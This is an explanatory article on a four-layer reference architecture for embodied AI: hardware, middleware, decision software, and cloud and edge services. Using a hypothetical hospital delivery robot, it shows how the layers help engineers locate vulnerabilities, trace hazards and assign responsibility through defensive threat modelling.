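# Layered Reference Architectures for Embodied AI: Locating Vulnerabilities, Tracing Hazards and Assigning Responsibility

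## What are the four layers of an embodied AI system?

An embodied AI system is a machine whose learned software senses the world, decides what to do and acts physically, then senses the result and decides again. Self-driving cars, drones and service robots qualify when learned models steer them, but a factory robot arm that repeats one programmed weld does not. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of what makes such machines unsafe, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see the closed loop between action and observation as the decisive difference from other AI. An image classifier that mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost produces only a wrong label on a website, but in a moving car it produces a wrong movement, and the car's momentum can enlarge the error before the software senses its surroundings again. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress in their own survey of the field that the harm may also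 be irreversible.

An embodied AI system contains motors and batteries, an operating system, neural networks and a link to a data centre, and people who understand one of these seldom understand the rest. A reference architecture gives them a common plan by describing the parts of a whole class of systems, what each part is for, and the interfaces between them. The US Department of Defense found the term used in so many ways that its chief information officer issued a definition. *Reference Architecture Description* (2010) defines a reference architecture as an authoritative source that "guides and constrains" the design of particular systems, in which real components then replace the abstract ones. An international standard on the subject, ISO's *Enterprise, systems and software — Reference architectures*, was still a draft in June 2026.

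Feng and colleagues propose a reference architecture with four layers: physical hardware, middleware, decision software, and cloud and edge services. They offer it as one analytical tool among several, and manufacturers are not required to follow it. Another survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), sorts its material into five layers. The journal *AI Plus* received Feng and colleagues' article on 14 June 2026, accepted it on 20 September and published it online four days later, so other researchers have had little time to dispute it. The article is a review, so its evidence about what fails in each layer comes from experiments that other groups ran on particular sensors, robots and cars.

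The running example is an imaginary wheeled robot with a single arm that carries medicines, samples and linen around a hospital. It closely resembles Moxi, made by the American company Diligent Robotics. According to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*, Moxi carries up to 70 pounds, uses its arm to operate doors and elevators, and relies on the hospital's Wi-Fi, onboard computers and cloud software. In *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, Diligent's new owner, Serve Robotics, reports more than 25 hospital facilities and over 1.25 million deliveries. The Robot Report wrote that a second version, Moxi 2.0, was reaching more hospitals in August 2026.

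### Faults, hazards, safety and security

Suppose a smear of disinfectant gel dries on the window of the robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, and the smear is one. It lies dormant while the robot charges. When the robot drives off, the smear blocks part of the beam, and the robot's map shows free floor where a linen trolley stands. That wrong internal state is the error. If the robot then drives into the trolley, its service has departed from correct service, which is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the next scan or a second sensor corrects the map in time. The paper also defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that allows an external one to do damage, such as a message channel that accepts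 commands from any sender.

A hazard is a state of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual of a method of hazard analysis, defines it as a state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions of the surroundings. It warns analysts against listing broken parts as hazards, since a broken part is only one possible cause. For the hospital robot, a hazard would be travelling too fast to stop within the stretch of floor that its sensors can see. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, the robot needs a distance of

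*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

A robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops in 0.8 metres. If it can see one metre past the corner of a doorway, it can stop in time. A freshly mopped floor might halve its braking, which would increase the stopping distance to 1.3 metres, farther than it can see. The robot is then in a hazardous state, although every component works as its maker intended. The state is hazardous even in an empty corridor at night, where nobody comes to harm.

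Engineers have traditionally sorted such dangers by cause. Safety covered accidents, meaning random faults and unintended interactions, while security covered deliberate acts by an adversary. (Chinese, as Feng and colleagues note, has a single word for both.) In a machine that moves, either kind of cause can produce the same false sensor reading. Suppose a glass door reflects a robot's laser at an odd angle, and the software registers an obstacle where there is none. The robot brakes hard, and a porter pushing a bed runs into it from behind. Somebody who deliberately shines a laser at the sensor can cause the same false detection and the same collision, and the data may not show whether it was an accident or an attack.

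How new this finding is depends on how safety is defined. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and they count malicious acts among the faults. By that definition, an attack that ends in a collision is a safety failure. The cause still matters when estimating risk, because stray reflections occur at some rate that testers can try to measure, whereas an attacker chooses the place and time and can repeat the attack.

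### The layers and the interfaces between them

The physical layer (L1) holds the sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level signals. An earlier version of Moxi, described in *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, had a camera at the front, a lidar at the rear and a jointed arm with a rubber grip, as well as the wheels and battery that any such robot needs. Feng and colleagues call L1 the last line of defence against physical harm. Faults in the higher layers reach a patient through an actuator that moves when it should not or fails to stop.

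The next layer up is the middleware layer (L2). It contains a real-time operating system, which makes sure urgent tasks finish on time; drivers, small programs that each operate one device; the communication buses; and the middleware proper, a message system that connects the robot's programs. ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, commonly runs on a message standard called DDS. In such a system, a program publishes its data under a named topic, such as "laser scan" or "desired velocity", and every program that subscribes to the topic receives the data, so the programs do not address each other directly.

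The decision layer (L3) covers perception (working out what is around the robot), planning (choosing a course of action) and control (turning that course into commands). This layer has changed the most in recent years, as developers increasingly rely on large general models instead of writing or training a separate program for each task. These models include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions.

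The cloud-edge layer (L4) consists of remote servers and nearby "edge" computers. Developers use it to collect data from many robots, train models on that data and send out over-the-air (OTA) updates, which are new software, firmware or model weights delivered through a network. Moxi's maker rents part of this layer. AWS's *Diligent Robotics Case Study*, a vendor's own account, describes Moxi as built with Amazon's edge-computing and deep-learning services.

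The survey names an interface between each pair of adjacent layers. L1 and L2 connect through device drivers and low-level buses and signals, and L2 and L3 through the middleware's topics. L3 and L4 connect through the network, remote application programming interfaces (APIs, which let one program call another), and the pipelines that carry updates down to the machine and telemetry (data on the machine's condition) back up.

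### One delivery, down and up again

A nurse on the fourth floor orders a box of infusion sets. A fleet service in L4 picks a free robot and sends it a network message with a pickup point and a destination. In L3, the planning software works out a route to the destination by way of the elevator, and the control software turns each stretch of the route into a velocity, such as 0.8 metres per second straight ahead. The control software publishes this velocity on a topic. The program that runs the wheels subscribes to the topic and divides the velocity by the wheel radius. For wheels with a radius of 10 centimetres, 0.8 metres per second becomes 8 radians per second, or about one and a quarter turns per second. A software driver sends this figure to the motor controllers over a CAN bus, a shared cable first common in cars. The controllers turn the wheels by rapidly switching the current on and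 off and varying the share of each cycle for which it flows, a technique called pulse-width modulation (PWM).

The command starts as a goal and ends as physical quantities. The fleet service at the top sets the goal without information about physical conditions, such as a corridor that somebody has just mopped. The motor controller at the bottom can reject a speed or current above its limit, but it receives the same command of 8 radians per second whether the robot is heading for the elevator or for a man on crutches. The problems a check can catch therefore depend on the interface where an engineer puts it.

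Meanwhile, sensor data travel the other way. The lidar's pulses bounce back from a bed parked across the corridor, a driver converts their travel times into distances, and the middleware publishes these with a time stamp. Perception software in L3 marks the bed as an obstacle, the planner lowers the velocity, and the next command goes down. This loop runs many times a second and should not depend on the hospital's Wi-Fi. A much slower loop passes through L4. The robot uploads its record of the blocked corridor, developers train a new model on records from the whole fleet, and an update changes how every robot responds to parked beds. Diligent advertises such a loop for its new robot, Moxi 2.0. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Diligent Begins Rolling Out Moxi 2.0 Delivery Robot for Hospitals* describes experience from working hospitals flowing into the company's cloud training infrastructure.

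### Where the boundaries lie in a real machine

Feng and colleagues describe the boundaries as logical, so they separate functions and need not match physical divisions in the machine. Their lists overlap a little, with drivers and buses appearing both as contents of L2 and as the interface between L1 and L2. Products cross the boundaries far more. IEEE Spectrum's *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* reports that Diligent built its early prototype of Moxi with a mobile base from Fetch Robotics and an arm from Kinova. The article suggests that a company interested in arms and people would want navigation and obstacle avoidance to work without effort on its part. If the base came with those functions, that one product covered everything from the wheels in L1 to route planning in L3.

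Other machines divide the layers differently. A developer may run the planner on a remote server, which puts an L3 function on L4 hardware. An over-the-air update can replace firmware in the lower layers without passing through the decision software. Anyone who applies the scheme to a robot must first work out where its interfaces are, and must do so again after a redesign.

With that caveat, the layers also apply to quite different machines. The survey maps connected self-driving cars onto them, as the right-hand column shows.

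| Layer | Hospital robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Physical (L1) | Camera, lidar, wheel motors, arm, battery | Cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors; steering, brakes, propulsion |
| Middleware (L2) | Operating system, drivers, buses, message topics | In-vehicle operating systems, drivers, communication software, middleware |
| Decision (L3) | Obstacle detection, route planning, control of arm and wheels | Localization, perception, prediction of other traffic, planning, motion control |
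| Cloud-edge (L4) | Task dispatch, fleet records, model training, updates | Detailed maps and models in the cloud, fleet data, remote diagnostics, OTA updates |

### Three concerns that add up

Engineers' idea of a safe robot has widened over the past three decades, and Feng and colleagues trace three concerns that have built up. The first, with industrial robots, was component failure, such as a sticking brake or a bug in a control program. Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218 address it with hazard analysis, redundancy and graded reliability targets for each safety function, mostly in L1 and L2. Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, added the concern of harmful contact. An arm with no faults can still crush a hand, so the specification ISO/TS 15066 tabulates how much force and pressure the human body tolerates, and designers build arms that yield or stop on touch,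 which links L1 to the control software in L3. Learned decision-making added a third concern, unsafe decisions. The hospital robot could have working brakes and a gentle grip and still hand a patient someone else's medicine. This concern involves all four layers, since the bad decision may originate in a sensor reading, a message, a model or the model's training data. The standards for it, mainly UL 4600 and ISO 21448 so far, are still being developed. The earlier concerns still apply, so a robot that makes good decisions also needs working brakes.

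### What the layers are for

Feng and colleagues claim that their division helps with three jobs, not that it is the best for every purpose. The first job is locating vulnerabilities. If the hospital robot races down a corridor, the cause may be a faulty wheel sensor, a forged message on the velocity topic, a bad plan or a defective update. These causes produce the same symptom, but each belongs to a different layer and needs a different repair.

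The second use of the layers is to trace hazards. Faults seldom stay in the layer where they begin. An analyst can follow a false value from one interface to the next until it causes a movement. The path from the false value to the movement is called a propagation chain.

Assigning responsibility, the third purpose, is the least developed in the survey, which leaves legal and economic questions aside and covers only the point that clear layers can support audits and accountability. But the need for it is clear from robots such as Moxi, whose prototype joined a base from one company to an arm from another, and whose current version depends on Amazon's services and each hospital's wireless network. If such a robot injures someone, an investigator has to establish which interface the wrong value crossed and which of these parties had agreed to check it there.

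## Where do the layers come from, and how else can the system be divided?

Robot engineers have designed layered architectures since the 1980s, using "layer" to mean a behaviour, a kind of memory, a time scale or a kind of component. Feng and colleagues build their four layers on this tradition. But the older architectures mostly divide up the control program, nearly all of which falls within L3. An investigator who uses one will find fine distinctions within the decision software but very little about message buses or updates.

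### From behaviours to time scales

Until the mid-1980s, most designers of mobile robots divided control into three stages. A sensing system built a model of the surroundings, a planner used the model and a goal to make a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), planning took so long that the surroundings could change before the plan was ready. If one step of the plan had an unexpected outcome, the robot might also carry out the next steps in the wrong situation. Roboticists called the result "running researcher syndrome" because somebody would end up chasing the robot to press its emergency stop.

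*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead divides the controller by behaviour, so that each layer contains whatever sensing and acting its own task requires. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and level 3 builds a map and plans routes. The levels continue up to level 7, at which the robot reasons about how objects behave and adjusts its plans. A builder debugs level 0 thoroughly, never alters it again, and adds the next layer on top. The higher layer can read the lower one's data, suppress its signals and substitute others. If the higher layer is late with a result, the lower one carries on, so a hospital robot built this way should still avoid beds after its route planner has frozen.

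Upper layers' ability to replace the signals of lower ones was also the weakness of the design. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that designers could not work on the layers independently because the upper ones interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones. A small change near the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller. Hartley added that the low level should sometimes override the high one. The feature is also awkward for safety, since an upper layer can replace the values of the layer that avoids collisions. The most impressive robot of this school, Herbert, fetched soda cans, but according to Gat there is no record of it ever completing the task flawlessly.

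Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a design with three parts. A controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall. A deliberator does slow work such as planning. A sequencer between them chooses which loop to run and reacts when a step does not go as intended. Gat argues that the design has three parts because they differ in what they store. The controller stores as little as possible, the sequencer remembers the past, and the deliberator holds predictions about the future. Without memory, a robot may drive into a wall that its sonar briefly misses because the sound glances off a smooth surface. Relying on predictions is also risky, since the robot may drive down a corridor that has changed since it made the plan. Gat also wants the controller's programs to detect their own failures and leave recovery to the other two parts, since nobody can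 write programs that never fail on a real robot.

*4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) divides the system by time scale. Orders pass down a hierarchy of eight levels, each of which plans further ahead and in less detail than the one below it. Most of the team worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and they wrote the architecture for the Army's unmanned vehicles.

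| Level | What it coordinates | Looks ahead | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | Companies, 160 or more vehicles in all | 24 hours | Every 2 hours or sooner |
| Company | Platoons, 40 or more vehicles | 5 hours | Every 25 minutes |
| Platoon | Sections, 10 or more vehicles | 1 hour | Every 5 minutes |
| Section | Several vehicles | 10 minutes | Every minute |
| Vehicle | The subsystems of one vehicle | 1 minute | Every 5 seconds |
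| Subsystem | The components of one subsystem | 5 seconds | Every 0.5 seconds |
| Primitive | Groups of actuators | 0.5 seconds | Every 0.05 seconds |
| Servo | Individual actuators | 0.05 seconds | Every 0.005 seconds |

Feng and colleagues summarize 4D/RCS as dividing the system into sensing, world modelling, value judgment (the weighing of costs, risks and benefits) and behaviour generation. In 4D/RCS itself, these are functions, not layers, and they recur in the control nodes at every level from the actuators to the battalion.

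4D/RCS has a provision that would suit the hospital robot well. Because radio contact on a battlefield is unreliable, each vehicle carries copies of its superiors' control nodes, which estimate what the superiors would order if they were in touch. A robot that loses the hospital's Wi-Fi in an elevator similarly needs enough of the dispatcher's knowledge on board to finish the delivery or wait somewhere harmless. In the four-layer scheme, this means running a copy of an L4 function on the robot itself. It is unclear whether the upper levels of 4D/RCS worked in practice. Albus (2002), in *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, reported in April of that year that only the lower levels were fully implemented, although he called the results "extremely positive".

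### From control programs to whole machines

None of these architectures gives the operating system or the training data its own layer. Those concerns came from software engineering. Feng and colleagues trace a progression from object-oriented programs to component-based ones, then to service-oriented and finally cloud-native robots. A cloud-native robot relies on remote servers for part of its computing and data storage, so describing it means recording where each program runs as well as what it does.

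The IEEE 1872 family of standards gives robotics a shared vocabulary in the form of an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. ISO 22166 sets rules for modularity in service robots, which it divides by component and interface. A division by component suits a machine that combines several suppliers' products, like the early Moxi, because it shows where each product ends. But it does little to help an investigator find a fault inside a product as broad as Moxi's bought-in base.

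Feng and colleagues wanted one scheme that would cover both classical robot control and the new general models, so they defined the layers by mixed criteria. L1 contains things of one physical kind, L3 contains functions, L2 contains whatever mediates between L1 and L3, and L4 is defined partly by location. This breadth is the scheme's main advantage over the older architectures, and it is also why some items, such as drivers, fit in more than one layer.

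### Rival divisions

The closest alternative is in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that appeared in February, seven months before the four-layer one. It divides the machine by function into perception, decision and reasoning, and behaviour planning and control, and adds the physical environment, including the people in it. Yue Zhang of Shandong University is an author of both surveys, so even a single researcher can find different divisions useful for different purposes.

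Cyber-physical models divide the system more coarsely, into computation and the physical process it measures and influences. They are good at showing how a physical disturbance reaches the software and how a software fault affects the physical world. Feng and colleagues object that such models may group middleware with learned decisions, which makes a late message hard to distinguish from a bad decision.

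Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, include people in the architecture. Their unit is the "ego system", which can be a car, a surgeon or a whole hospital. Every ego system has the same eight functional layers, including one for reflexes and one for moral rules. At each layer the system holds beliefs about its surroundings, which the analyst compares with the ground truth, meaning what an all-seeing observer would record. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has not yet noticed some light rain and overestimates its distance from another car. They generally require a belief to be within a set margin of the truth after a set delay, and both limits depend on what the system is trying to do. They have practical reasons to treat human beliefs the same way, since pilots' mistaken ideas about what an autopilot was doing have led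 to several crashes.

Engineers who work to functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 divide the system by safety function. One such function, "stop before touching a person", runs from a sensor through some logic to a brake. The engineers set a reliability target for the whole chain, so this division deliberately cuts across the layers. It is a good way to make sure that somebody has designed and tested each protection, but it is less helpful with dangers for which nobody thought to specify a function.

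### One collision under three schemes

Suppose the hospital robot is uploading its records at the end of a shift. The upload takes so much of the onboard computer's time that lidar scans reach the planner half a second late. The robot is travelling at 0.8 metres per second when a nurse steps out of a side room 0.8 metres ahead and stands still, because the robot has always stopped for her before. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it would normally stop in 0.56 metres. The late scans add 0.4 metres, so the robot needs 0.96 metres to stop and hits her at nearly 0.6 metres per second.

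The four layers let an investigator trace the failure from one interface to the next. An upload to L4 starves the message system in L2, the planner in L3 works from an old scan, and the wheels in L1 keep turning. This path suggests adding a check between L2 and L3 that slows the robot whenever scans are older than some limit. However, the layers don't include the nurse, so this account leaves out her expectation that the robot would stop.

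Under Ma and colleagues' scheme, the collision looks like a failure of perception, or perhaps of planning. The scheme draws attention to the planner's decision to drive at full speed on poor information, a fault that the hardware and software layers can obscure. Ma and colleagues observe that components in these systems rarely pass on the uncertainty in their results, so the machine acts when it ought to slow down and look again. But the scheme's three functions don't include the upload or the message system, so a developer who read only "perception failure" might spend a month retraining an obstacle detector that had worked correctly.

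Damm and colleagues would find two false beliefs. The robot was too slow to update its belief that the corridor was clear, and the nurse believed that the robot had seen her. The remedy might include a light on the robot that shows when it has detected somebody. Their layers are much less useful for finding the program that caused the delay because, as they note, engineers may distribute the eight functions quite differently in the software.

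Every part of this robot did roughly what its designer intended. The upload was legitimate, the scan was accurate when the lidar made it, and the planner's route was right for the corridor as scanned. Ma and colleagues warn that individually safe decisions can combine, across layers or over time, into unsafe behaviour. No division into layers removes that problem, but the four-layer scheme identifies the interfaces where such combinations can occur.

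### When one model does everything

Recent models raise a harder objection to division by function. A VLA has to perceive, plan and control as it turns camera images into robot actions, but it need not produce a list of obstacles or a route that an engineer could inspect. Ma and colleagues name OpenVLA and RT-2 as examples, and say that such designs bind a language model's reasoning to the robot's physical actuation. This is hard to reconcile with the separate layers in their own diagram. If a VLA had driven into the nurse, the messages between programs would not show whether it had failed to detect her or had detected her and chosen a bad movement.

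The four-layer scheme is less affected, because perception, planning and control already share L3. Images still reach the model through drivers and topics, and its commands still leave through them, so a program in L2 can check the age of each image and the size of each commanded velocity, whatever kind of model is used. Updates to the model's weights still arrive from L4. However, the scheme locates faults less precisely, because L3 is now a single block of perhaps billions of parameters. A developer could also connect the model directly to the camera and motor drivers to gain speed, which would remove the topics and leave the drivers and buses as the only interface on board.

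Some developers keep a division inside the model. In a two-speed design, a slow reasoning model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast motor policy turns the reasoning model's output into movements. Developers often call the two parts System 2 and System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for deliberate and automatic thought. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* also uses these terms in its account of layered controllers. The design resembles the deliberator and controller of the 1990s, except that both parts are now learned.

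Suppose the hospital robot's slow model produces five outputs a second and its motor policy produces a hundred. Each slow output governs 20 motor commands. If the slow model stalls for a second, the policy issues 100 commands based on an old output, and unlike Brooks's level 0, it may not have been built to behave sensibly on its own. An engineer can guard against this with a time limit, without understanding what passes between the two models.

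Checking the content is harder, and depends on its form. If the slow model passes on a target position or a sentence such as "put the box on the lower shelf", a separate program can compare it with a map of forbidden areas or a list of permitted actions. The two models may instead communicate through a long string of numbers whose meaning they acquired in training. The interface still exists, but an engineer cannot easily write a rule for it about shelves or people. Brooks advised in 1986 that when an interface begins to rival the complexity of the components it connects, the designer should rethink the interface or divide the system differently.

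If the slow model is too large for the robot's computer and runs on a remote server, the interface inside L3 becomes one between L3 and L4. A weak Wi-Fi signal can then cut the slow model off from the part of the system that controls the robot's movements.

These schemes differ on where to put motion control, which turns a chosen path into movements of wheels or joints. Feng and colleagues put it in L3. Ma and colleagues group it with motion planning, to connect the robot's goals to its actuators. In 4D/RCS it belongs largely to the Servo and Primitive levels, and in a two-speed design the motor policy takes over much of it. It is also spread across the robot's components, from the control software down to the motor controllers. If the robot's maker assumes the motor supplier enforces the speed limit, while the supplier assumes the control software does, nobody enforces it. Assigning motion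 control to L3 does not prevent this mistake, so the maker and the supplier have to agree on which program applies the limit.

### How new is the four-layer scheme?

Feng and colleagues claim that "no existing survey rigorously addresses all four layers", but their own comparison table is evidence against this. It lists 24 earlier surveys, with a tick wherever a survey covers a topic systematically in a dedicated section. A 2025 article in Chinese by Xu and colleagues, on the governance of embodied AI, has ticks for all four layers, for unsafe decisions and for risks that cross layers. Feng and colleagues may mean "rigorously" as a higher standard than a tick. They also write that surveys of self-driving cars cover L1, L2 and L4, but only one of the four such surveys in the table has a tick for L4.

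The table does show, more narrowly, that Feng and colleagues' survey is the only one with ticks in all seven columns. Xu and colleagues receive a partial mark in the last column, which is for safety benchmarks. Feng and colleagues awarded the marks themselves, so even this result needs some caution.

The paper calls its layered scheme "not universally superior". It grants that a perception-planning-control pipeline describes the flow of a task, that network models emphasize communication, and that a component stack gives more detail about a particular platform. It claims that its own scheme strikes a balance by letting an analyst trace a risk across the layers without tying the analysis to one make of machine. This is plausible, but the hospital collision is weak evidence for it because the case is made up. A better test would give groups of investigators the same real incidents but different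 schemes, and compare how quickly each group found the faulty interface.

Feng and colleagues do not follow the four layers strictly in their own article. They give hardware its own section but cover L2, L3 and L4 in a single section because the three are closely coupled. The decision software depends on the middleware, and the cloud trains and updates that software, with the data passing through the middleware on the way.

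## How do the layers help to locate a vulnerability?

Security engineers look for weak points in a design by threat modelling, which they can start before the machine is built. They draw the system, mark each trust boundary (an interface where data or commands pass between parts with different levels of trust) and ask what an adversary could do there. Feng and colleagues intend their layers to separate "trust domains", so the three interfaces between the layers are natural places to start, though a real robot has other trust boundaries too.

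### From assets to threats

The engineer first lists the assets, meaning everything whose loss or corruption would matter. For the hospital robot, these include patients and staff, the medicines in its drawer, the delivery service, the map of the wards and the camera footage. Engineers commonly sort assets by confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with them) and availability. The University of York's *cobots threat modelling*, which applies this sorting to collaborative robots, puts physical safety under integrity, along with the rest of the robot's behaviour. In a hospital, however, safety can also depend on availability. If a robot breaks down and blocks a resuscitation trolley, it has lost only its availability, but a patient could die.

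The next step is a data flow diagram, with a box for each program, data store and outside person, and an arrow for everything that passes between them. Most of the arrows come from the delivery described in the first section, running from the dispatcher's task down to the motor current and from the lidar back up. Others have nothing to do with deliveries and are easy to forget, such as the one from the phone app that a technician uses to connect the robot to the Wi-Fi.

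The engineer then marks the arrows that cross a trust boundary, some of which lie inside a single layer. LeRobot, Hugging Face's software for training and running robot models, has a "policy server" that lets a robot use a model on another computer. The OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw through which an attacker could run any program on that computer without logging in. The model belongs to L3, but the weak point was the network connection to it, which an engineer who examined only the model's decisions would have missed.

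At each marked arrow, the engineer works through a checklist, usually STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. On the robot's velocity topic, spoofing would mean that another program poses as the control software. Tampering would change a command in transit, for example from 0.8 to 1.8 metres per second. Repudiation would let a sender deny having sent a command, which matters to whoever investigates a collision. Information disclosure would let an outsider follow the robot's movements, and denial of service could hold back a command to stop. Elevation of privilege would let a program set the speed when it is only allowed to display it.

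A valid signature settles only some of these questions. *Data centric threat modeling with surgical robots*, from the DDS software vendor RTI, describes a device that has permission to read the commands for a surgical robot's arm and therefore holds the key used to sign them. An attacker who controls the device can send the arm a correctly signed order to shut down during an operation. The signature proves only that the sender has the key, so the engineer must also ask who is entitled to write to a topic.

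### The hospital robot, boundary by boundary

The table applies these questions to a carelessly built version of the hospital robot. Its last column describes what a tester would look for when working with the owner's permission and with the robot's wheels off the ground.

| Boundary | What crosses | What the receiver accepts unchecked | Worst physical result | Evidence of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
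| Surroundings to sensors (L1) | Laser returns, light | Any return, whatever produced it | The robot fails to see a person | Lidar and camera disagree about an obstacle, and the robot keeps its speed |
| Drivers and buses (L1–L2) | Distances up, wheel speeds down | Any well-formed message on the bus | The wheels turn while a nurse is loading the drawer | A motor controller obeys a device that has no reason to set wheel speeds |
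| Topics (L2–L3) | Scans up, velocities down | Any program that publishes a velocity | The robot drives into someone at full speed | The wheels respond to a test program that nobody authorized |
| Network to the dispatcher (L3–L4) | Tasks down, telemetry up | Any task in the right format | A patient receives someone else's medicine | The robot accepts a task without proof of who sent it |
| Update channel (L4 to any layer) | Firmware, software, model weights | Any file at the expected address | Every robot in the fleet loses its speed limit | A test robot installs a file with no valid signature |
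| Setup and service connections (people to L2) | Wi-Fi settings, diagnostic commands | Anyone within radio range | A stranger steers the robot | An unknown phone can change a setting |

Real products have failed tests like those in the last two rows. The security company IOActive (2026) describes a window-cleaning robot that installed firmware without verifying its source, and a powered exoskeleton that accepted 177 Bluetooth commands, including motor commands, from strangers up to 70 metres away. IOActive had reported the same kinds of flaw in robots in 2017.

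Each row also points to a repair. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot from Bluetooth range. The robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby. Separately, a Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any customer who logged in, even if they didn't own the robot. These two weaknesses belong in different rows, although the symptom was a single takeover. Unitree fixed the cloud service for every customer with one change in July 2026. The Bluetooth weakness needed new firmware, which Unitree released on 1 September and which protects a robot only after someone installs it.

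The layers show where a weakness acts but not when it entered. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robots built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), sorts risks by seven components and by the stage of the robot's life at which each arises. Its components divide most of L3 into modules for perception, planning, policy and kinematics control. The stage is a useful addition to the table above. If someone corrupts the training data in March and the robot misjudges a doorway in October, the engineer needs both dates to work out the repair.

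### Which weakness comes first

A thorough analysis of even a small robot finds more threats than the robot's maker can deal with at once, so engineers rate each threat for likelihood and harm. Many engineers use DREAD, which scores a threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and averages the scores. Alias Robotics' *Threat Modeling the MARA Robot* applies DREAD, together with STRIDE, to an industrial arm. Averaging works poorly for machines that can injure people. Suppose an attack that drives a hospital robot into a patient scores 10 for damage but 3, 3, 2 and 2 for the rest, while a leak of the robot's ward map scores 4, 8, 6, 6 and 6. The averages are 4 and 6, so the leak is ranked as the more urgent threat.

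ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, avoids this problem by rating harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy separately, each from negligible to severe. Its threat analysis and risk assessment starts from the assets, as above, traces the paths by which an attacker could reach them, and rates how feasible each path is. One permitted method bases this rating on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need. The standard uses feasibility instead of frequency because, as noted in the first section, an attacker chooses the time and place. The analyst combines harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard does not apply to hospital robots, but its procedure could be used for them because no step is specific to cars.

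An attack tree helps with the feasibility rating. The attacker's goal stands at the top, and below it are the ways to achieve it. Where any one way is enough, the cost of the goal is that of the cheapest. Where the attacker needs several things together, the costs add up. Take the goal "the robot drives at a person", with invented costs in days of work:

- deceive the sensors: 15 days;
- get onto the robot's network (5) and publish a velocity (1): 6 days;
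- obtain the maker's signing key (60) and deliver a false update (10): 70 days.

The fastest attack takes 6 days. If the maker restricts who may publish velocities, and that step then takes 40 days, the second way takes 45. But the attacker can go through the sensors instead and reach the goal in 15. The restriction therefore adds 39 days to crossing one boundary but only 9 days to attacking the robot as a whole. An engineer who worked on L2 alone would not notice that the overall gain is so much smaller.

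Under IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, engineers group parts that need the same protection into zones, which are connected by conduits. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, against skilled attackers with ample resources. In the hospital robot, the motor controllers, the emergency stop and the program that limits speed could form one zone, and the conduit into it might carry only velocities. This zone would include hardware from L1 and a program from L2 because zones group parts by the protection they need rather than by function, as layers do. The engineer therefore has to draw both zones and layers.

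Zones are especially useful when a known flaw has not yet been fixed. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports a critical flaw in the software of Universal Robots' collaborative arms. Anyone who could reach one of the controller's network services could run commands on the controller without logging in. On an undivided factory network, an attacker could do this from a single infected workstation. If the arms were in their own zone, that workstation could not reach them, even without the manufacturer's patch.

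### The published threat model for ROS 2

The maker of a robot that runs ROS 2 can start from an existing threat model, *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala et al., 2019). It gives an overview of threats to robots in general and then analyses two machines: TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot for research and teaching, and MARA, the modular industrial arm in Alias Robotics' case study. According to the announcement, *ROS 2 Threat Model*, the threat model is meant to provide a framework for judging whether a commercial product built with ROS 2 is secure, and to guide improvements to ROS 2 itself.

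The document is still marked as a draft and warns that a product which counters every attack in it may still be insecure. It was last revised in January 2021, before the first VLAs, so it doesn't cover their particular weaknesses. It also analyses wheels and arms in separate examples. The maker of the hospital robot could draw on both, but would still have to work out what an attacker could do by extending the arm while the base is driving. Because it is a threat model, it covers adversaries and leaves out accidental hazards such as freshly mopped floors.

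### Where the recorded flaws lie

Records of flaws in other robots could help an engineer decide which boundary to examine first. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they depend on. The group's first analysis, reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., covered 1,134 records assessed by mid-November. Of these, 897 (79%) described flaws that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described flaws that required someone to touch the hardware.

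However, only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79% mostly describes other products. Of these, 167 describe vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for half of the robot records, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot vulnerabilities could have serious physical effects.

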